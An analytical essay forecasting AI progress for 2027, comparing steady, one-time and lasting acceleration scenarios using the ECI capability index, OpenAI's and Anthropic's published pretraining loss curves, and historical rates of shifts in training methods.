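The three positions on late 2024 imply different forecasts for 2027. A second case came in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply after barely moving for almost three years, but the capability indices stayed on the trend they had followed since o1.

### What each position implies for 2027

If progress is steady, models should pass expert scores in clusters wherever those scores lie close together on the ECI. A forecaster can predict the dates by extending the frontier's trend line to each test's expert score, but the predictions can be far off, as with ARC-AGI-1. Its human score of 77% corresponds to about 151 on the index, which the frontier passed in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in Epoch AI's data. The o3 preview had passed 77% eleven months earlier, in a run that cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. The case for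 steady progress would be much stronger if someone published predicted dates for a set of tests and models then passed the expert scores on those dates.

If late 2024 was a one-time jump, similar jumps will be rare. They will come when developers find an input that improves models, uses little compute and can be scaled up. The less compute the input uses at first, the longer the fast period can last. An input that starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months takes eight months to catch up with pretraining, while one that starts at 10% takes only four. The first sign that the fast period is ending would appear in a company's compute budget, which outsiders seldom see. Later, growth on the public index should fall back to six to eight points a year.

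If the faster pace is permanent, expert-level crossings will stay more frequent and no single quarter will stand out. Eight crossings happened between 2023 and 2025 as the frontier rose about 28 points, from GPT-4's 126.2 to Gemini 3 Pro's 154.0, or one for every 3.5 points. At the pace since o1, that would mean about one crossing every 95 days.

The table projects each position forward from Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 in June 2026. The steady rate is the slope of a single line from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. The one-time row assumes that the easy gains ended with Claude Fable 5. Each extra year of fast growth would add five to seven points to that row.

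| Position | Points a year | Best ECI score at the end of 2027 | Crossings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 11.2 | 180 | 3 |
| One-time jump | 6 to 8.3 | 172 to 175 | 2 |
| Lasting change | 13.4 | 183 | 4 |

A single model's score is uncertain by about three points either way, so a best score near 173 at the end of 2027 would suggest a one-time jump, and one above 180 would be evidence against it. The index can't be used to distinguish steady progress from a lasting change, because a line through the whole record already includes the fast years. Counting crossings won't distinguish them either, because the difference between three and four a year could easily be due to chance.

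### OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, plotted by release date. Loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Nine months at the new rate lowers loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. METR plotted an unreleased OpenAI model but left it out of the fit. Mowshowitz describes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and that model, so loss was probably still falling in November.

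The sevenfold figure is uncertain. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fitted the trend, according to Techkoll. The steeper of the two fitted lines covers only nine months, and the fit can't represent a sudden jump because the lines have to meet.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but if OpenAI did not correct for the change in how its models split text into tokens after GPT-4, the break would look sharper than it was. GPT-4o's tokenizer has about twice as many possible tokens as GPT-4's, so it splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens. These are harder to predict, which raises the average loss per token. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse relative to GPT-4 than it was, and the old line would be too flat. This can't explain the fall in 2026 itself, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

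The old rate also averages two very different periods. According to overfeed.news, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, so a single step accounts for most of the decline before 2026. Over the next two years, from GPT-4 to o3, loss fell by less than 0.01.

GPT-4.5 reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same in 2026. The first part of the 2026 drop in loss therefore only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached. Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Forum user gw (2026) guesses in *gw's Shortform*, based on the labels on OpenAI's chart, that this was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining.

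If that guess is right and we count only record lows, loss fell by about 0.07 a year from GPT-4.5 to Astra's release in November 2026. It fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, depending on which release of GPT-3.5 is the starting point. The rate of decline therefore rose by somewhere between a third and three-quarters, far less than sevenfold. This calculation understates progress in one respect, because GPT-4.5 was an unusually large run. If OpenAI matched its loss in 2026 with much less compute, counting only record lows would miss that gain.

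### A backlog of pretraining research

The stall and recovery fit an explanation that gw calls the null hypothesis METR has to reject. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply that research to several larger runs in quick succession, using computing capacity that pretraining had left idle. By gw's estimate, five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so a few overlapping runs would fit in that period.

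Two years of delayed progress plus nine months of new progress would be enough to explain the observed fall of 0.117 in loss, with no lasting change in the pace of research. Spread over those 2.75 years, the fall is about 0.043 a year. Before the stall, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, loss fell by 0.04 to 0.06 a year. The estimate is rough, because most of that earlier fall came from the single step to GPT-4.

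If gw is right, 2026 was another catch-up from a low base. On that view, reasoning training advanced quickly because developers had spent almost nothing on it, and pretraining did so because OpenAI had neglected it. The two accounts imply different losses for 2027. Starting from 0.76, loss would be about 0.72 a year later at the ordinary rate, but about 0.60 if the new rate continued. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. A model at 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate, or in about a year and a half to two years at the ordinary rate.

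The steep line can't continue for long. It would reach zero loss in under five years, but text contains choices that no model can predict. Nobody knows how low loss can go, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the drawbacks of the measure.

### Why the capability indices did not bend

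Better base models should have raised the indices much faster than they have risen. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher on AECI. At that ratio, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year. The ECI has gained 13.4 points a year since o1, and neither it nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break in early 2026.

The METR research note that Techkoll describes, published on 5 December 2026 by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, tentatively attributes the gap to how well models use extra output tokens. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. The researchers wrote that the balance between this skill and text prediction had varied across OpenAI's models. Neither index limits how much models write, so both measure the two abilities together. METR describes such notes as unfinished work that has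 had less review than its research reports.

The hypothesis fits the earlier record well. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal losses but very different index scores, and o3's advantage comes from how it uses a long answer. The hypothesis is harder to apply to 2026, because it explains why loss and the index can diverge but not why the index stayed almost exactly on its earlier trend.

One possible reason is that pretraining gains have been replacing fading gains from reasoning training. This is an inference that goes beyond METR's note. If better base models contributed more to the index in 2026 than in 2025 and total growth stayed the same, something else must have contributed less, and reasoning training is the obvious candidate. Its compute had probably come close to that of pretraining by the end of 2025, so further tenfold increases would no longer have been cheap. A weakness of this explanation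 is that the two changes would have to cancel out almost exactly, though that would be less of a coincidence if companies were moving a limited supply of chips to whichever kind of training improved models more per chip.

Other explanations don't involve fading. The ECI frontier is the best model from any company, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, so a break among OpenAI's models might not appear there. A better base model also takes time to show its full benefit, since a company adds reasoning training over several releases. Vladimir Nesov judged that GPT-5.5 was early in that process. The exchange rate comes from a single pair of models and may not hold at lower losses. Mowshowitz quotes the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

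Results from 2027 could help distinguish between the explanations. If the delay is the cause, the index should speed up as the newer base models receive more reasoning training. If reasoning gains are fading, it should slow down once OpenAI has used up its pretraining backlog. Comparing models at the same short answer length would test METR's hypothesis sooner. This would remove most of the benefit of extra output, so if the hypothesis is right, the February 2026 break should become visible.

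### Anthropic's loss and index curves

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR considers the change less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The companies used different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

| Company | Loss before 2026 | Loss in 2026 | Company's own ECI trend |
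|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nearly flat after GPT-4 | Clear break in February | Slope roughly doubled in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Falling steadily | Faster, but less clearly | Slope roughly doubled in late 2025 |

The weaker break in Anthropic's curve fits gw's account, because a company that had not stalled would have had no backlog to release. OpenAI's index trend steepened more than a year before its loss did, which fits Kaplan's argument that loss misses much of what makes models capable.

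The dates in the last column come from nostalgebraist (2024), *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024 and was still active in late 2026. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived, which put OpenAI in the lead. Anthropic's slope did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, which put Anthropic in the lead. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's change may be the same speed-up from reasoning training, arriving a year later, though some people credit it to AI agents helping with AI research.

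If each company speeds up once, when it adopts large-scale reasoning training, the frontier can keep its faster pace while the lead changes hands, but it won't double its pace again for that reason. The next acceleration would come from a company that has yet to adopt the method at scale, and it would affect the frontier only if that company took the lead. The data behind this argument are sparse, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, and two doublings of similar size don't prove a common cause.

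Another reading of the same period combines a jump with a change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's AECI scores, which included unreleased models, and expected a substantial jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, followed by moderate acceleration. METR's assessment had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the slope before Mythos. Epoch AI found the same combination for reasoning models in general. A larger model family and a new training method can evidently produce the same pattern on an index, so the shape of a trend is a poor guide to its cause.

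### How often new methods arrive

The historical rate of shifts in AI methods is very uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's list of major methods, from deep learning in 2010 to chain of thought in 2024, has three shifts after its starting point, or 0.18 a year over almost 17 years. If shifts arrive at random at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in any given year is 16%. With only three events, the 95% interval is 4% to 40%.

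Even that range is too narrow. People drew up the list in hindsight, and it leaves out methods that developers hoped would matter but didn't. The gaps between entries shrink from seven years to five to two, which might mean that shifts are speeding up or that recent events seem more important than older ones. The list would also change if it included mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of a model for each token, or if it combined human-feedback training and reasoning training into one entry because both use reinforcement learning.

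A new method also doesn't always bring a jump in scores. Human-feedback training and instruction tuning, which trains a base model on examples of requests and good responses, together turned text predictors into usable assistants. The ECI begins with GPT-3.5 in 2022, so it has no earlier trend for measuring the effect of either method, or of the transformer, which arrived around 2017. GPT-4 brought a jump of about seven points without any method on the list, and most of that probably came from a larger pretraining run. Reasoning training is the only listed shift with an index trend on both sides of it, so any estimate of how often new methods cause jumps rests on one case.

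Ordinary improvement also produces gains of a similar size, without any famous new method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that better algorithms and data cut the training compute needed for a given ability several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Some of these estimates could change by nearly a factor of 10 under different assumptions. At threefold a year, two years of ordinary improvement would about match Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training, a compute-equivalent gain of 10. At tenfold a year, one year would be enough. A shift like reasoning training stands out mainly because its gain arrives within months.

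Gains can arrive in batches when methods help only in large runs, a property Davidson calls scale dependence. Researchers may find several such methods during a period of small runs and see little benefit from any of them. The next large run would then produce all of the gains at once. This would make a jump more likely after a pause in scaling than during steady growth, and it would fit gw's account of OpenAI in 2026. A forecaster would learn more from a company's recent history of large runs than from the average interval between famous methods.

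### Pachocki's statement about 2027

Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could "conceivably" see an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, similar to the recent one in mathematics. Lorica summarises the idea as a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Pachocki's statement carries some weight because he knows OpenAI's unreleased results. But he gave no probability, and he was arguing that developers should agree on limits to pretraining, an argument that is stronger if progress is fast.

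At the historical rate of method shifts, a new one in 2027 is possible but unlikely. An even chance in a single year would require 0.69 shifts a year, about four times the historical average. AI assistance could raise the rate. Davidson (2026) judged in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of compute. If this also doubled the rate of method shifts, the chance of one in 2027 would be about 30%, with a range of 7% to 65% because the historical rate is uncertain.

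Davidson also thought that some of the recent speed-up had come from reinforcement learning making progress easier, and that compute could still become a bottleneck later. The burst Pachocki describes could also consist of many smaller improvements found by AI systems in the same year, rather than a shift in method, and the historical list gives little evidence of how often that happens.

Loss alone could be misleading in 2027 because developers can manipulate it. Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. Lorica describes a related concern of Anthropic's, that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. A jump after such a limit would appear on the capability indices but not in loss, as happened with o1.

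Anthropic's curve would be better evidence of a burst than OpenAI's, because a steep fall at OpenAI in 2027 could still come from the last of its backlog. Anthropic's loss never stalled in the same way, so a sharp break there would be much harder to explain as catching up.
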